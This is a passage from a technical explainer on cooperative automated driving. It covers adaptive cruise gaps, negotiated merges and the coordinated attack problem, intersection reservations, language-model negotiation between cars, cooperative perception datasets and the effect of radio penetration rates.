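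If the link stays down, the follower needs a longer gap. *Cooperative Adaptive Cruise Control for a Platoon of Connected and Autonomous Vehicles* (2018) gives a minimum for the time gap multiplied by the controller's cut-off frequency, a measure of how quickly it responds. For plain ACC the minimum is 1.41. Of the three cooperative modes, the minimum is 0.62 for one, and the other two work with any positive value.

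When a car loses its link, opening the gap disturbs traffic. Going from 0.6 to 1.4 seconds at 30 metres per second means dropping back 24 metres, which takes 12 seconds at 2 metres per second slower than the car ahead. If ten followers lose their links together, the last has to drop back 240 metres. *Cooperative Adaptive Cruise Control for Connected Autonomous Vehicles by Factoring Communication-Related Constraints* (2018) recommends the same time gap with and without the link, so that switching does not cause oscillations. But a gap long enough for plain ACC eliminates most of the extra capacity.

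A short line of cars can tolerate more error growth from car to car after the link fails. If errors grow by 10% per car, they reach 1.8 times their original size after six followers, but 6.7 times after twenty. Cars in a short line can therefore open their gaps gradually, as long as each one brakes immediately when its own radar shows the car ahead braking.

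## How can vehicles agree on who goes first?

When two cars need the same piece of road at a merge or a crossing, one has to wait. Exchanging plans reveals the conflict but doesn't settle it, because both cars may plan to go first. The cars can negotiate by radio, or a roadside controller can decide for them. Recent research has also used language models to negotiate for the cars.

### Asking the other car

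J3186, the American standard for negotiated manoeuvres, defines request and reply messages. According to *V2X Misbehavior in Maneuver Sharing and Coordination Service* (2022), a request describes the manoeuvre and lists every vehicle involved, and the reply includes a coded reason. A manoeuvre can have several parts. In an overtake, for example, one car first changes lane so that another can pass.

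The standard leaves many decisions to whoever implements it. Molina-Masegosa, Avedisov and colleagues (2026), in *When Cooperation Should End*, describe a complete version, which they simulated for lane changes on a highway. In the merge, it would work as follows:

1. **Awareness.** Both cars broadcast their planned paths at least once a second. The merging car finds that the main-road car is in its way, and forecasts that it could merge if that car slowed a little.
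2. **Request.** The merging car sends a request every 100 milliseconds. Each one identifies both cars and the manoeuvre, and gives the time the negotiation began and the time the merge should finish.
3. **Response.** If the main-road car refuses, it keeps its plan and broadcasts it again within 100 milliseconds. If it accepts, it sends a response every 100 milliseconds. Without an acceptance within one second, the merging car gives up.
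4. **Confirmation.** The merging car confirms the deal every 100 milliseconds. Once the main-road car receives a confirmation, it starts to slow and reports its status at the same rate.
5. **Execution.** The main-road car slows at 2 metres per second squared for one second and then holds its speed. The merging car moves over once the gap is big enough.
6. **Timeout.** If the merge is still incomplete three seconds after its planned finish, both cars drop the deal. The planned finish can be at most five seconds ahead, so no deal lasts longer than eight seconds.

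If no message is lost, steps 2 to 4 take about 0.2 seconds, during which a merging car travelling at 30 metres per second covers 6 metres. If the negotiation runs to its one-second limit, the car covers 30 metres of slip road. Häfner and colleagues also treat one second as the limit, because the traffic may change too much during a longer negotiation.

The main-road car falls 1 metre behind its original plan in the first second and 2 metres more in each later second, so after five seconds the gap is only 9 metres longer. The request therefore works only if the gap was already almost big enough, and the merging car has to predict that before sending the request.

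Those predictions can fail even after the other car has agreed. Molina-Masegosa and colleagues therefore added a cancellation message, which the requesting car sends when it no longer has a reason to change lane. It repeats the message every 100 milliseconds until the other car goes back to broadcasting its ordinary plan. In the simulation, this halved the average time that cars spent in agreements that did not lead to a lane change. Cars started 20% to 30% more negotiations in medium and heavy traffic, but successful lane changes rose by only 5% to 7% over most of that range, because many of the extra agreements also failed. An agreement commits the car behind to making room but does not help the merging car predict traffic further ahead.

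Neither SAE nor ETSI specifies which car to ask. The car immediately behind the gap is the obvious choice, but it may be travelling too fast to make room without braking hard. In *Multi-Target Maneuver Coordinations*, Molina-Masegosa, Avedisov and colleagues (2026) let the requesting car consider up to four cars in the next lane. The second car was the partner in 20% to 30% of agreements, the third in about 0.5%, and the fourth in none. The success rate stayed about the same, so including the second car mostly added opportunities to coordinate.

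European cars will probably negotiate differently. In ETSI's scheme, a car can agree to a request simply by changing its own path. Häfner and colleagues call this implicit cooperation, and the American approach explicit. They write that after an explicit negotiation, every party can be sure that all have agreed to the same manoeuvre, but this is not strictly true because radio messages can be lost.

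### Why the cars can never be certain

Computer scientists call this the coordinated attack problem. Two generals on opposite hills will win if they attack together, but a general who attacks alone will lose. They can communicate only by messengers, whom the enemy may capture. The first general proposes dawn. The second agrees but doesn't know whether the reply got through, and so can't be sure the first will attack. The first can confirm, but then has the same doubt about the confirmation.

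No number of further messages solves this. Suppose some exchange guaranteed that both generals attack together, and take the shortest such exchange. The sender of its last message can't tell whether it arrived, so the sender has to attack either way. The other general must then attack too, even if that message is lost. The last message was therefore unnecessary and a shorter exchange would have worked, which contradicts the assumption that this one was the shortest.

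If losses are independent, repeating a message makes it unlikely that every copy is lost. Even a link that delivers only 62% of messages would lose ten in a row about once in 16,000 attempts. But a lorry between two cars could block all ten copies.

A protocol therefore has to be safe even when one car believes there is a deal and the other doesn't. The negotiated merge handles the possible losses like this:

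| Messages lost | What the merging car does | What the main-road car does |
|---|---|---|
| Every request | Gives up after one second | Carries on, unaware of the request |
| Every response | Gives up after one second | Waits for a confirmation, then gives up at the same deadline |
| Every confirmation | Believes it has a deal and waits for a gap | Never slows, and drops the deal at the one-second deadline |
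| Every status message | Waits for a gap, then merges if it is safe | Slows as agreed |

In the third row, the cars disagree about whether they have a deal. No gap opens, so the merging car stays in its lane until it receives the other car's ordinary plan or its timer runs out. The messages include the start and finish times, so both cars can calculate the same deadlines without exchanging another message. The timeouts can't rule out disagreement, but they limit how long it can last.

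The merge is safe because the merging car moves only into a gap that actually exists and can still stop if none appears. Timeouts alone don't prevent a collision. At 25 metres per second, braking at 6 metres per second squared, the car needs 52 metres to stop. If it still has no gap when only that much lane is left, it has to brake, whatever the main-road car has agreed to. If the main-road car fails to keep the agreed gap after the merging car has started to move over, both cars have to rely on their sensors and brakes.

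If the timeout is too short, cars abandon agreements that one more repeated message would have completed, but if it is too long, a car may keep making room for another that has given up. *AutoMCM* (2021) describes an earlier protocol with seven message types, including an acknowledgement and a cancellation. Vehicles drove 15% faster with it at 30 km/h and 28% faster at 50 km/h. Its tolerance of lost messages depended on the timeout settings.

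### Reserving a place at a junction

At a busy junction, many pairs of cars would have to negotiate at once. *A Multiagent Approach to Autonomous Intersection Management* (Dresner and Stone, 2008) instead has a computer at the junction, called the intersection manager, decide who goes first. An approaching car requests a reservation by sending its arrival time, speed, size and ability to accelerate and brake. The manager divides the junction into a grid of tiles and simulates the car's path across it. If another car has already reserved any tile on that path for the same moment, the manager rejects the request. Otherwise it reserves the tiles and tells the car when to enter and how it may accelerate. No car may enter without a reservation.

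For example, two cars, each 5 metres long, are travelling at 20 metres per second on crossing roads. Their paths share one tile, 4 metres square. Car A reaches the tile 4 metres into the junction, and car B reaches it 8 metres in.

| Request | Enters the junction | Occupies the shared tile | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car A | 0 s | 0.20 to 0.65 s | Accepted |
| Car B, first request | 0.10 s | 0.50 to 0.95 s | Refused |
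| Car B, second request | 0.30 s | 0.70 to 1.15 s | Accepted |

Car B is delayed by 0.2 seconds. It can lose this time by driving 1 metre per second slower for four seconds before the junction, so neither car stops. Car A leaves the tile when car B is 1 metre away, 0.05 seconds before car B enters it. The full scheme adds safety margins, so car B would be delayed slightly more. Human drivers couldn't safely cross this close together.

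Dresner and Stone measured delay as the extra travel time a junction causes. They simulated three lanes in each direction and a speed limit of 25 metres per second. With reservations, the average delay reached 0.35 seconds in heavier traffic. A computerised stop sign, which made every car halt, added about 3 seconds even in light traffic. In an earlier test with one lane in each direction, the heaviest traffic overloaded traffic lights with cycles of 10, 30 and 50 seconds, while reservations on a two-by-two grid added less than a tenth of a second. They report that reservations can cut delay by two orders of magnitude, though lights that adapt to traffic would presumably have done better than the fixed-cycle lights they tested.

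Early versions had problems that a real system would also have to solve:

- **Gridlock.** At first, cars had to hold a constant speed inside the junction. A car that had slowed down while waiting for a slot then took longer to cross, which made the next car slow down too, until traffic stopped. The researchers fixed this by letting cars accelerate as they crossed.
- **Blocked front cars.** Cars further back could reserve the tiles that the first car in their lane needed. The manager now estimates each car's distance from the junction and tends to refuse those behind a car that is still waiting.
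- **Grid size.** With a coarse grid, cars whose paths never cross can still compete for a tile. A finer grid avoids this, but the computing load grows with the square of the number of tiles along each side.

The scheme handles lost messages by having each side act on the safer assumption. A car that has received no confirmation acts as if it has no reservation, while the manager treats every confirmation it sent as received. If a confirmation is lost, some tiles stay empty and the car sends another request. The manager can't withdraw a reservation, because it could never safely assume that the car had received the withdrawal. In the variant described in *A Market-Inspired Approach for Intersection Management in Urban Road Traffic Networks* (2014), a new request deletes the car's previous reservation, which frees the unused tiles.

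The manager mostly doesn't need to predict the movements of cars with reservations, because its schedule specifies where each one should be and when. It still has to allow for anyone without a reservation, including pedestrians. Dresner and Stone kept traffic lights for human drivers, while automated cars with a reservation could drive through on red. The benefits were largest when fewer than 10% of drivers were human.

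At a merge, vehicles share a single stretch of lane, so a controller mainly has to set their order and spacing. In SAE International's roadside-directed merge, the merging vehicles also exchange status messages or requests. Because the controller decides, two cars can't get stuck revising their plans in response to each other. But main-road cars can't wait outside the conflict area for permission, as cars at a junction can. If one of them doesn't receive an instruction to open a gap, the merging car has to wait.

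*Replacing the Stop Sign* (VanMiddlesworth, Dresner and Stone, 2008) proposed a system without a controller, because the infrastructure for a controller was too expensive for some junctions.

### Negotiating in plain language

Fixed protocols cover only the manoeuvres their designers thought of. Language models could in principle negotiate over an unusual situation, such as a half-blocked junction, and they leave a record that people can read.

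In *LangCoop* (Gao, Wu and colleagues, 2025), each car sends a text message of less than 2 kilobytes describing its position, speed, surroundings, nearby objects, where it is heading and what it intends to do. The receiving car's model combines this with its own camera view and chooses how to drive. The researchers ran ten scenarios in CARLA, a driving simulator, with two cooperating cars among other traffic. They scored each car from 0 to 100, based on how much of the route it completed, with penalties for collisions and traffic violations. In the best set-up, one car scored 48.8, the paper's headline result, and the other scored 33.1.

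Natural language has a clearer advantage in explaining a car's actions than in keeping messages short, the benefit its supporters emphasise. *Automated Vehicles Should be Connected with Natural Language* (2025) gives the example of a car that explains it is slowing for an unsteady cyclist. The sentence takes less than 100 bytes, while the sensor data behind it would take megabytes. The standard shared-object messages in the Dresden test bed were also small, at about 40 bytes per object, but they leave out the reason for the car's action.

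In LangCoop, the cars exchange descriptions and intentions. In *CoLMDriver* (Liu, Liu et al., 2025), they negotiate. Cars whose planned paths conflict form a group and take turns sending a message. One car then summarises what each has offered to do, and each car's planner turns that car's part into a path. An evaluator scores the result for safety and efficiency, while a language model judges whether all the cars have agreed. The feedback from these checks goes into the next round. Meanwhile, a separate, faster system keeps driving each car.

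*CoLMIN* extends this approach by having the cars propose several options in each round, so that they don't get stuck defending one plan each. It allows up to three rounds and uses the best-scoring option if no plan reaches the required score. The two systems ran in the same ten types of scenario in CARLA:

| | CoLMDriver | CoLMIN |
|---|---|---|
| Driving score, no other traffic | 88.5 | 90.1 |
| Success rate, no other traffic | 80% | 81% |
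| Driving score, with other road users | 77.1 | 78.9 |
| Success rate, with other road users | 63% | 67% |

Success means completing the task with a full driving score. Negotiation clearly helps, since CoLMIN's driving system succeeded in only 13% of runs without it. But even with negotiation, about one run in three fell short of a full score when other road users were present. The study left out planners that treat cooperation as a mathematical optimisation problem, so it doesn't show that negotiating in language works better than a fixed protocol.

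The main problem is speed. CoLMIN's negotiations took 9.5 seconds on average, against 8.1 seconds for the baseline, although more of them ended in agreement (86% against 34%). In 9.5 seconds, a car travels 95 metres at 10 metres per second and 285 metres at 30. By contrast, Lo Cigno and Segata estimate in *Cooperative Driving* that corrections during a highway merge have to arrive within a few tens of milliseconds. CoLMIN's fast controller partly makes up for the delay. In the merging scenario, CoLMIN's driving score fell by only about 3% when the simulation included the models' computation time. But a slow negotiation has to start early, so it depends on predicting further ahead.

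Newer models and faster computers should shorten the wait. Another approach is to share something other than sentences. *LACO* (2026) considers language exchange infeasible for real-time driving because a model with 7 billion parameters can take over 8 seconds, so its cars share a compressed form of their models' internal numbers. With one driving model, this raised the driving score by 8.8 points over driving without cooperation. However, people can't read those numbers, and Gao and colleagues warn that sharing a neural network's internal features causes trouble when cars run different networks, as cars from different makers probably would.

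Using natural language doesn't solve the coordinated attack problem either. An "agreed" message can get lost just like a coded confirmation, so a language-based system would need the same timeouts and the same check that the gap exists.

### From simulators to real roads

Vehicles have negotiated who goes first mostly in simulators and on test tracks. The lane-change negotiations, the reservation system and the three language-based systems were all tested in simulation. Cars have negotiated a right turn at the Mcity test track, and the Federal Highway Administration has run cooperative merges on a closed track. Lorry platoons have covered thousands of miles on public roads, but their order is already settled when they link up.

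In 2023, Häfner and colleagues, two of whom worked at BMW, wrote that carmakers were introducing radio warnings but that cooperative manoeuvres were further off. Hu, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Embodied Autonomous Driving*, reviewed about 400 publications and found that most testing still used simulators, prepared benchmarks and recorded data. They add that coordination by large AI models lacks safety guarantees that can be verified in real time in open traffic.

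Prescriptive control may be easiest to introduce in a closed space. In one type of automated valet parking, the car carries out driving actions that the garage's equipment sends it. In October 2022, Germany's motor transport authority published the requirements for such systems.

### Why would another car give way?

Under ordinary traffic rules, the main-road car usually has priority, so it can refuse a merging car's request without doing anything wrong. Accepting delays it by only 0.3 seconds if it falls back 9 metres at 30 metres per second. If it refuses and the merging car has to stop, the merging car loses about 12.5 seconds even if a gap appears at once, assuming it brakes at 3 metres per second squared and pulls away at 2.

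If one company runs both cars, the decision is easy because its fleet saves 12.2 seconds overall. A robotaxi operator could therefore start with its own vehicles. If the cars belong to different makers, one passenger loses 0.3 seconds while someone else benefits. Software that counts only its own passenger's time would refuse every request.

The simulations largely assume that cars are willing to help each other. In the 2025 lane-change study, Molina-Masegosa and colleagues list lost messages and a car already being busy with another deal as the two reasons a negotiation might fail. The high success rates with shared plans therefore apply to traffic in which cars help whenever they can, and don't show how often cars from competing makers would help each other.

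A common rule could solve this, because most cars will sometimes need to merge. For example, every car might have to accept a request that delays it by less than half a second and saves the other car more time. Each maker would gain on average, but a maker whose cars made requests and never accepted any would gain more. A regulator could look for this behavior in records of refused requests. It would be harder to check whether a car had exaggerated its delay or lied to gain priority.

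Reservation systems also need a rule for who goes first. Dresner and Stone serve requests in the order they arrive. This rule needs little information and treats every carmaker alike, but it ignores how urgent each journey is, so they add an exception for emergency vehicles. *Legal and ethical implications of applications based on agreement technologies* (2024) describes an alternative by Vasirani and Ossowski, in which cars bid for reservations according to how much their drivers value time. An auction gives self-interested cars a reason to accept the outcome, but it also lets people who can pay more wait less on a public road.

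Liability may also make carmakers cautious. Häfner and colleagues point out that nobody has settled who is responsible if one car acts solely on messages from another and crashes. In the German valet parking scheme, the infrastructure provider is liable for an accident while the system is operating, but nothing comparable exists for two cars from different makers. The researchers suggest borrowing from research on Byzantine fault tolerance, which studies how computers can agree even when some fail or send false information. They propose that, in the meantime, every car at least share its plan for the next 3 to 5 seconds, so that cars with incompatible negotiation protocols could still use one another's plans.

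## Can vehicles and roadside sensors see for one another?

Suppose a pedestrian steps off the kerb just beyond a parked van, which blocks an approaching automated car's view. The car's software can't predict the movements of someone its sensors haven't detected. An oncoming car with a clear view could report the pedestrian by radio. Engineers call sharing detections this way cooperative perception.

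If the van is 2 metres wide and the pedestrian walks at 1.5 metres per second, they come into view after 1.3 seconds. Suppose the automated car is then 20 metres away. With half a second to react and braking at 6 metres per second squared, it needs 23 metres to stop, so it is still moving when it reaches the pedestrian's path. The car was 38 metres away when the pedestrian stepped off the kerb, so a report at that moment would have let it stop with 15 metres to spare.

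Cooperative perception can cover road users who transmit nothing, such as a pedestrian without a radio, as long as a connected vehicle or roadside sensor has detected them.

### Three things a car could send

- **Raw sensor data.** The oncoming car sends its lidar points. The receiver shifts them into its own coordinates, adds them to its own points and looks for objects in the combined cloud.
- **Neural-network features.** The sender's network converts its lidar points into a grid seen from above, with a set of learned numbers in each cell. The receiver merges this grid with its own, for example by keeping the larger number in each cell, and then looks for objects.
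- **Object lists.** The sender finds the objects itself and sends their positions, sizes and headings. The receiver adds them to its own list and removes duplicates.

Xiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *V2X-Real*, compared all three on recordings from two cars and two roadside units, mostly around one busy junction. They scored each method by average precision, which runs from 0 to 100 and is higher when a method finds more real objects and reports fewer false ones. Here, and elsewhere in this section unless stated, a detection counts if its box overlaps the true box by at least 0.5. Overlap is the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover.

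| What partners send | Size of one message | Sending time at 1.6 Mbit/s | Cars | Pedestrians | All classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | None | None | 35.9 | 13.1 | 21.2 |
| Object lists | Up to 5.4 KB | 0.03 s | 43.1 | 11.8 | 23.0 |
| Raw lidar points | About 2.4 MB | 12 s | 47.6 | 16.0 | 29.1 |
| Features | About 8 MB | 40 s | 60.3 | 18.6 | 35.8 |

The sizes come from *LR-V2X* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026), which tested on the same dataset. Real C-V2X radios achieved the rate of 1.6 megabits per second on the road. The accuracy scores come from synchronised recordings, so they don't account for sending time.

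Sharing features worked best, which is surprising because the sender computes them from the raw points, so they can't contain more information than the points do. Features probably did better because the merging network learns how much weight to give each sender, whereas the raw-data method treats every point alike.

The gains were smallest for pedestrians, the case in the opening example. Sharing features raised the pedestrian score by 5.5 points, while sharing object lists lowered it slightly. Xiang and colleagues point out that a pedestrian usually reflects only a few lidar points. The overlap test is also hard to pass for something half a metre wide, so a detection accurate enough for a car to brake can still fail.

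Object lists are the easiest to share between manufacturers, because any receiver can interpret a position and a size, and Europe already has a standard message for them. Features work only if the receiver's network can interpret the sender's. *V2X-DSC* (Zeng, Li and colleagues, 2026) names two frameworks, HEAL and STAMP, intended to let cars with different sensors and networks cooperate without retraining every system. Raw points are easier to interpret than features, but they take far too long to send.

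### How much sharing helps on real roads

The other widely used real-road dataset, DAIR-V2X, pairs one car with one roadside unit at Chinese junctions. Yang, Bu and colleagues report an overall score of 59.3 for the car alone, 68.6 with raw points and 76.2 with their own compressed features. They also report 66.3 for object lists, but that figure is doubtful because their object-list scores at each distance are identical to those of the car alone.

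*How Evaluation Choices Change the Measured Benefit of Cooperative Perception* (Zhao, Tang and Zhang, 2026) audits this kind of evidence and concludes that sharing adds 7 to 15 points on real data. The lower figure is the gain from adding one roadside unit on DAIR-V2X, and the higher is the gain from sharing features in the V2X-Real table above.

The audit also shows how easily such numbers change. Its first test on V2X-Real merged all types of road user into one class and ignored distant objects, and sharing seemed to add only 1.6 points. That model had trained on less data, so the choice of test explains only part of the difference. Repeating a training run with a different random seed changed one score by about a point, so small differences between competing methods mean little.

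A partner also has to be nearby. In one part of V2X-Real, the car had no partner within 70 metres in 27% of frames. In another part, it lacked one in only 7 of 1,253 frames. An average over either part is weak evidence of how often a car on an ordinary road would have a partner nearby.

### Shrinking the message

An uncompressed feature grid is far too large for the radio. In an example from Zeng and colleagues, a grid of 256 by 256 cells with 64 numbers in each takes about 16 megabytes. Sending ten grids a second would require more than a gigabit per second.

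Their method makes the message about 800 times smaller than the 8-megabyte grids that other methods send on DAIR-V2X:

1. The sender drops cells that probably contain only empty road.
2. It replaces the numbers in each remaining cell with the closest entry in a shared table of 64 patterns, so it has to send only the entry's index.
3. It packs the indices using shorter codes for the common ones.
4. The receiver rebuilds the grid, using its own view of the scene to fill in what it can already predict.

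The resulting messages are about 10 kilobytes each on DAIR-V2X and 18 on V2X-Real. Accuracy was 75.8 on DAIR-V2X and 44.9 on V2X-Real, compared with 74.8 and 42.6 for an established method that sent more than 8 megabytes. The gain on DAIR-V2X is within the variation that Zhao and colleagues measured between training runs, but the results suggest that most of the original message was redundant.

Yang, Bu and colleagues use the receiver's own view in a similar way to repair damaged messages. Even when 90% of each message was lost, their method scored 66.9 on DAIR-V2X, well above the 59.3 of a car using only its own sensors.

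Both methods are weaker for the pedestrian behind the van, because the receiver's own view can help rebuild the parts of the scene that both cars can see but contains nothing about the pedestrian. In LR-V2X's tests, adding the receiver's view improved the repaired result by 11.6 points at a looser overlap threshold of 0.3, far more than any other input. If the part of the message that describes the pedestrian is lost, the receiver has little to rebuild it from, and the failure would barely change an average over all objects.

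### What a delay does

A shared detection describes the past. If a car crossing a junction at 50 km/h appears in a message that is 0.2 seconds old, it has moved 2.8 metres since. Whether it still counts as a correct detection depends on its length L and the distance d that it has moved:

overlap = (L − d) / (L + d)

For a car 4.5 metres long:

| Age of the message | Distance the car has moved | Overlap with its old position | Distance a pedestrian has moved |
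|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 s | 1.4 m | 0.53 | 0.15 m |
| 0.2 s | 2.8 m | 0.24 | 0.3 m |
| 0.9 s | 12.5 m | None | 1.35 m |

With a threshold of 0.5, the detection passes after 0.1 seconds and fails after 0.2.

Delays on a real link are longer than that. For *CooperScene*, Wu, Mo and colleagues (2026) fitted three cars and a roadside unit with lidar and commercial C-V2X radios, and recorded them meeting at junctions, highway ramps and car parks. They measured how long the data from all three partners would take to arrive, and how accurate each method would be with that delay. The table shows three of these methods.

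| Method | Data from three partners | Delivery time | Score with instant delivery | Score with real delays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V2VNet | 30 MB | 107 s | 75 | 23 |
| V2X-ViT | 1 MB | 10 s | 74 | 52 |
| CoSDH | 0.18 MB | 0.9 s | 73 | 61 |

A car on its own scored between 18 and 24. Sharing with V2VNet therefore added almost nothing in practice, although in theory it is nearly as accurate as any of them, while CoSDH kept most of its benefit. That benefit is larger than the 7 to 15 points in the audit, probably because Wu and colleagues arranged for the vehicles to arrive together and their list of true objects combines what all the vehicles saw.

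Yang, Xu and Yang (2026), in *Fresh, Not Full*, looked for a way to recover the accuracy lost to delay. They replayed the public part of the CooperScene recordings with CoSDH's messages about 0.8 seconds late. In one scene, a car moved 5.6 metres during the delay, and the receiver missed it and falsely detected a car at its old position.

They then added a small update that arrived on time. An update covering the areas where the sender was most confident it had detected an object recovered less than 5% of the loss, because a stationary car is easy to detect and the old message already had it in the right place. An update covering the areas that had changed most recovered about 80%, using only 6% as much data as the full message. In a smaller test, an update nearly twice as large arrived a tenth of a second late and scored 5.4 points lower.

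The sender keeps a copy of what the receiver currently holds so that it can detect what has changed. It can then instruct the receiver to keep an area as it is, clear it, fill it with a forecast that both vehicles can compute, or replace it with new data. Clearing and replacing old areas cut ghosts by 89% compared with sending complete messages every time.

This works only if the sender knows which messages have arrived, but receivers don't acknowledge ordinary V2V broadcasts. The replay assumed that the sender knew this and that both vehicles always knew their exact relative position.

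Delay is easier to correct for with object lists. If the list includes each object's speed, the receiver can estimate where the object is now, as it does with a status message. After a delay of 0.2 seconds, the crossing car's estimated position would be off by only 12 centimetres, even if the car had begun to brake hard.

### What a position error does

The sender reports where an object is relative to itself, so any error in its own position carries over to everything it reports. An error in its heading also shifts the reported positions, and the shift grows with distance. If an oncoming car's heading is off by 1 degree, it will place a pedestrian 50 metres away almost 0.9 metres to one side. That could be enough to report them on the pavement when they are in the road.

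Zhao and colleagues added random errors to the vehicles' positions in a simulated dataset. Accuracy fell from 90 to 85 as the typical error rose from zero to 0.6 metres. The roadside unit's position was known exactly in the simulation, and the researchers expect accuracy to drop more on real roads.

Errors also make it harder to tell whether two reports describe the same object. If the oncoming car reports a pedestrian 2 metres from where a roadside camera places one, there could be one pedestrian or two. In *How the Fusion of Onboard Sensors and V2X Data can Improve* (2026), cars that shared detections were aware of about 98% of the vehicles around them, and no connected car had detected the other 2%. With high sensor noise, they were aware of around 75%.

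### Which vehicles should share

More partners provide more viewpoints but also put more data on the same channel. In the CooperScene tests, V2VNet scored 33 with one roadside partner and 23 with three partners, because the additional data arrived even later.

Some methods limit what each partner sends. CoSDH, for example, sends only areas that the sender sees well and the receiver does not. Others choose the partners. Sarlak, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Assisted Coalition Formation for Cooperative Perception in Autonomous Driving*, look for a group of vehicles with different views and good radio links. They represent each vehicle's view as a list of numbers and score a group by how different those lists are. For two vehicles whose views have similarity c, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical, the score is based on

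1 − c²

Two cars driving nose to tail, with a similarity of 0.95, would score about 0.1. Two cars on opposite sides of the van, with a similarity of 0.2, would score 0.96.

In simulations with 20 candidate vehicles, the method scored 1.65 on a combined measure of variety and radio efficiency, against 0.90 for a random choice. It was designed to maximise this score, so the result doesn't show that it would find more hidden pedestrians. It also treats all differences in view as equally useful, but the best partner for the car approaching the van is whichever can see the area behind the van, even if its view is otherwise unremarkable.

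### Sensors on poles

A roadside unit with a camera or lidar can provide the same service as the oncoming car. FAME gives the example of equipment at a crossing that alerts nearby vehicles to an approaching pedestrian. Because the equipment stays in one place, engineers can measure its position once, with precision. It can also monitor the crossing when no connected car is passing. Mounted on a pole, it can often see over a parked van.

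In V2X-Real, each roadside unit had two cameras and a lidar with a range of up to 40 metres, while the lidar on the cars reached 200 metres. Wu and colleagues mounted a lidar on a traffic-light pole. The dataset *V2X-Radar* adds a type of radar that works well in bad weather and also measures height.

Roadside units can also help each other. When the two units in V2X-Real shared lidar features, their average score rose from 26.1 to 50.3 and their pedestrian score from 15.8 to 30.5, a much larger gain than cars got from sharing. Xiang and colleagues left detection from roadside cameras to later work, but expect the fixed view to make detection easier.

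How much a roadside unit adds depends on whether other connected cars are nearby. In the simulated dataset, where several always were, Zhao and colleagues found that removing the unit lowered performance by only 0.1 points overall, but by 1.2 points for objects more than 30 metres away. In their first analysis of V2X-Real, the unit appeared to help 17 times as much when no other connected car was around, but those frames also contained more distant objects. The ratio was about 3 in a broader set of scenes and 1.7 within the only scene that allowed a direct comparison.

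Few junctions have such equipment so far, and a vehicle that relies on it also needs some way to detect a false report.

### From seeing to predicting

Most research on cooperative perception stops at detection, according to *Toward Scalable Architectures for Multimodal LLM Based Cooperative Autonomous Driving*. But in V2V-LLM, as Sarlak and colleagues describe it, a central language model uses features from several connected cars to answer questions about where objects are, which ones matter and what path a car should take. *V2V-GoT* builds on this approach for scenes in which a large nearby object blocks a car's sensors, and breaks the reasoning into linked steps.

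Wu and colleagues tested whether shared features also improve forecasts of how other cars will move. Overall they did, especially further into the future. But one of the two systems did worse at short range when it had partners, and they suspect that the extra information interfered with the merging.

Sharing should improve forecasts because the predictor receives data on the pedestrian's movements while they are still hidden behind the van. When they emerge, it already has a record of them walking 2 metres towards the lane at a steady speed, whereas without sharing it would have almost no data to work from.

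But that record fits both a pedestrian who will stop at the edge of the van to look for traffic and one who will keep walking and be in the middle of the lane 1.3 seconds later. An object list doesn't include signs that might tell them apart, such as whether the pedestrian is looking at a phone. Even with a perfect view, the oncoming car would have to predict whether the pedestrian will stop.

The report does give the car more time. Suppose the car brakes at 3 metres per second squared as soon as it has processed the report. By the time it has slowed to 30 km/h, it is 11 metres from the pedestrian's path and can still stop within 10 metres. The pedestrian has been in view for a second by then, so the car's own sensors can show whether the pedestrian has stopped. The car has to allow for the pedestrian stopping or continuing, but it doesn't have to predict which. A merging car can use the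 same approach only until its lane runs out.

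## What happens when many road users send nothing?

The merging car can use a message from the main-road car only if both cars have working, compatible radios. Let p be the penetration rate, the share of vehicles that carry such a radio. If equipped cars are spread evenly through traffic, the chance that two cars meeting at random both have one is p². The chance that four cars arriving at a junction could all coordinate by radio is only p⁴.

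| Share of vehicles equipped | Both cars in a pair | All four cars at a junction |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1% | 0.01% |
| 33% | 11% | 1% |
| 50% | 25% | 6% |
| 71% | 50% | 25% |
| 90% | 81% | 66% |

Suppose that from now on every new vehicle had a radio, and that owners replaced the oldest fifteenth of the fleet each year. A third of vehicles would have radios after five years and two thirds after ten, so both vehicles would have one in 11% of pairs after five years and 44% after ten. But people also scrap fairly new cars. If a car's age made no difference to its chance of being scrapped, only half the fleet would have radios after ten years, and only a quarter of pairs would be connected. Newer cars tend to cover more miles, so the share of connected pairs on the road would grow a little faster.

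The formula also assumes that equipped cars mix evenly with the rest. Suppose a quarter of a city's traffic is in one district, where 40% of cars have radios, and no car elsewhere has one. The citywide rate is 10%, so the formula gives 1% as the share of pairs that can communicate, but the true figure is 4%. Lorries in a platoon are an extreme case, because equipped lorries deliberately drive together. The formula overestimates the share when radios are incompatible. If half of all cars had a radio, split equally between DSRC and C-V2X, the formula would give 25%, but only 12.5% of pairs could communicate.

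If a share p of vehicles have radios, two vehicles chosen at random can exchange messages with probability p², but a vehicle that already has a radio can do so in a share p of its encounters. Messages from traffic lights need only one equipped vehicle.

### How the benefits grow

*Impact of ADAS and V2X Penetration Rates on Cooperative Active Safety* (Lucas-Estañ, Coll-Perales and colleagues, 2025) simulates emergency braking on a highway where cars average 130 km/h. Every car has a human driver, who takes 2.5 seconds to respond without a warning and 0.75 seconds after one appears on the dashboard. A warned driver therefore travels about 60 metres less before braking. The warning can come from the car's own sensors, which detect only the car directly ahead, or from a radio message, which can come from several cars ahead.

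Sensors did better when few cars were equipped, because they need nothing from the other car. Radio did better once about 20% of cars had the equipment. Collisions halved when 66% of cars had sensors, 55% had radios, or 45% had both. At 55%, only 30% of pairs can communicate by radio, so the benefit grew faster than the formula implies, presumably because an equipped driver can receive messages from any of several cars ahead, and by braking early also gives the driver behind more time.

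The comparison somewhat understates what sensors can do, because in this simulation they only warn the driver, while many real cars brake automatically. The simulation also assumes that every warned driver reacts promptly and brakes hard.

The gains came later in a study of hidden road users. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Analysis of Cooperative Perception for Occlusion Risk Mitigation*, used recordings of real traffic at junctions in four Chinese cities and on American roads. For each period in which one road user was hidden from another, they added up a risk score that rises with relative speed and falls with the square of the distance. They then assumed that some vehicles shared what they detected, and measured how much risk remained in the most dangerous tenth of cases:

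| Vehicles sharing | Risk remaining, all 12 scenarios | Risk remaining, merging lane |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 85–93% | 88% |
| 50% | 65–82% | 72% |
| 75% | 35–64% | 51% |
| 90% | 16–42% | 34% |
| 100% | 0–25% | 25% |

A quarter of the risk in the merging lane remained even with every vehicle connected, because some cars were hidden from all the others. But a connected car can report its own position in an ordinary status message, which should remove much of the remaining risk.

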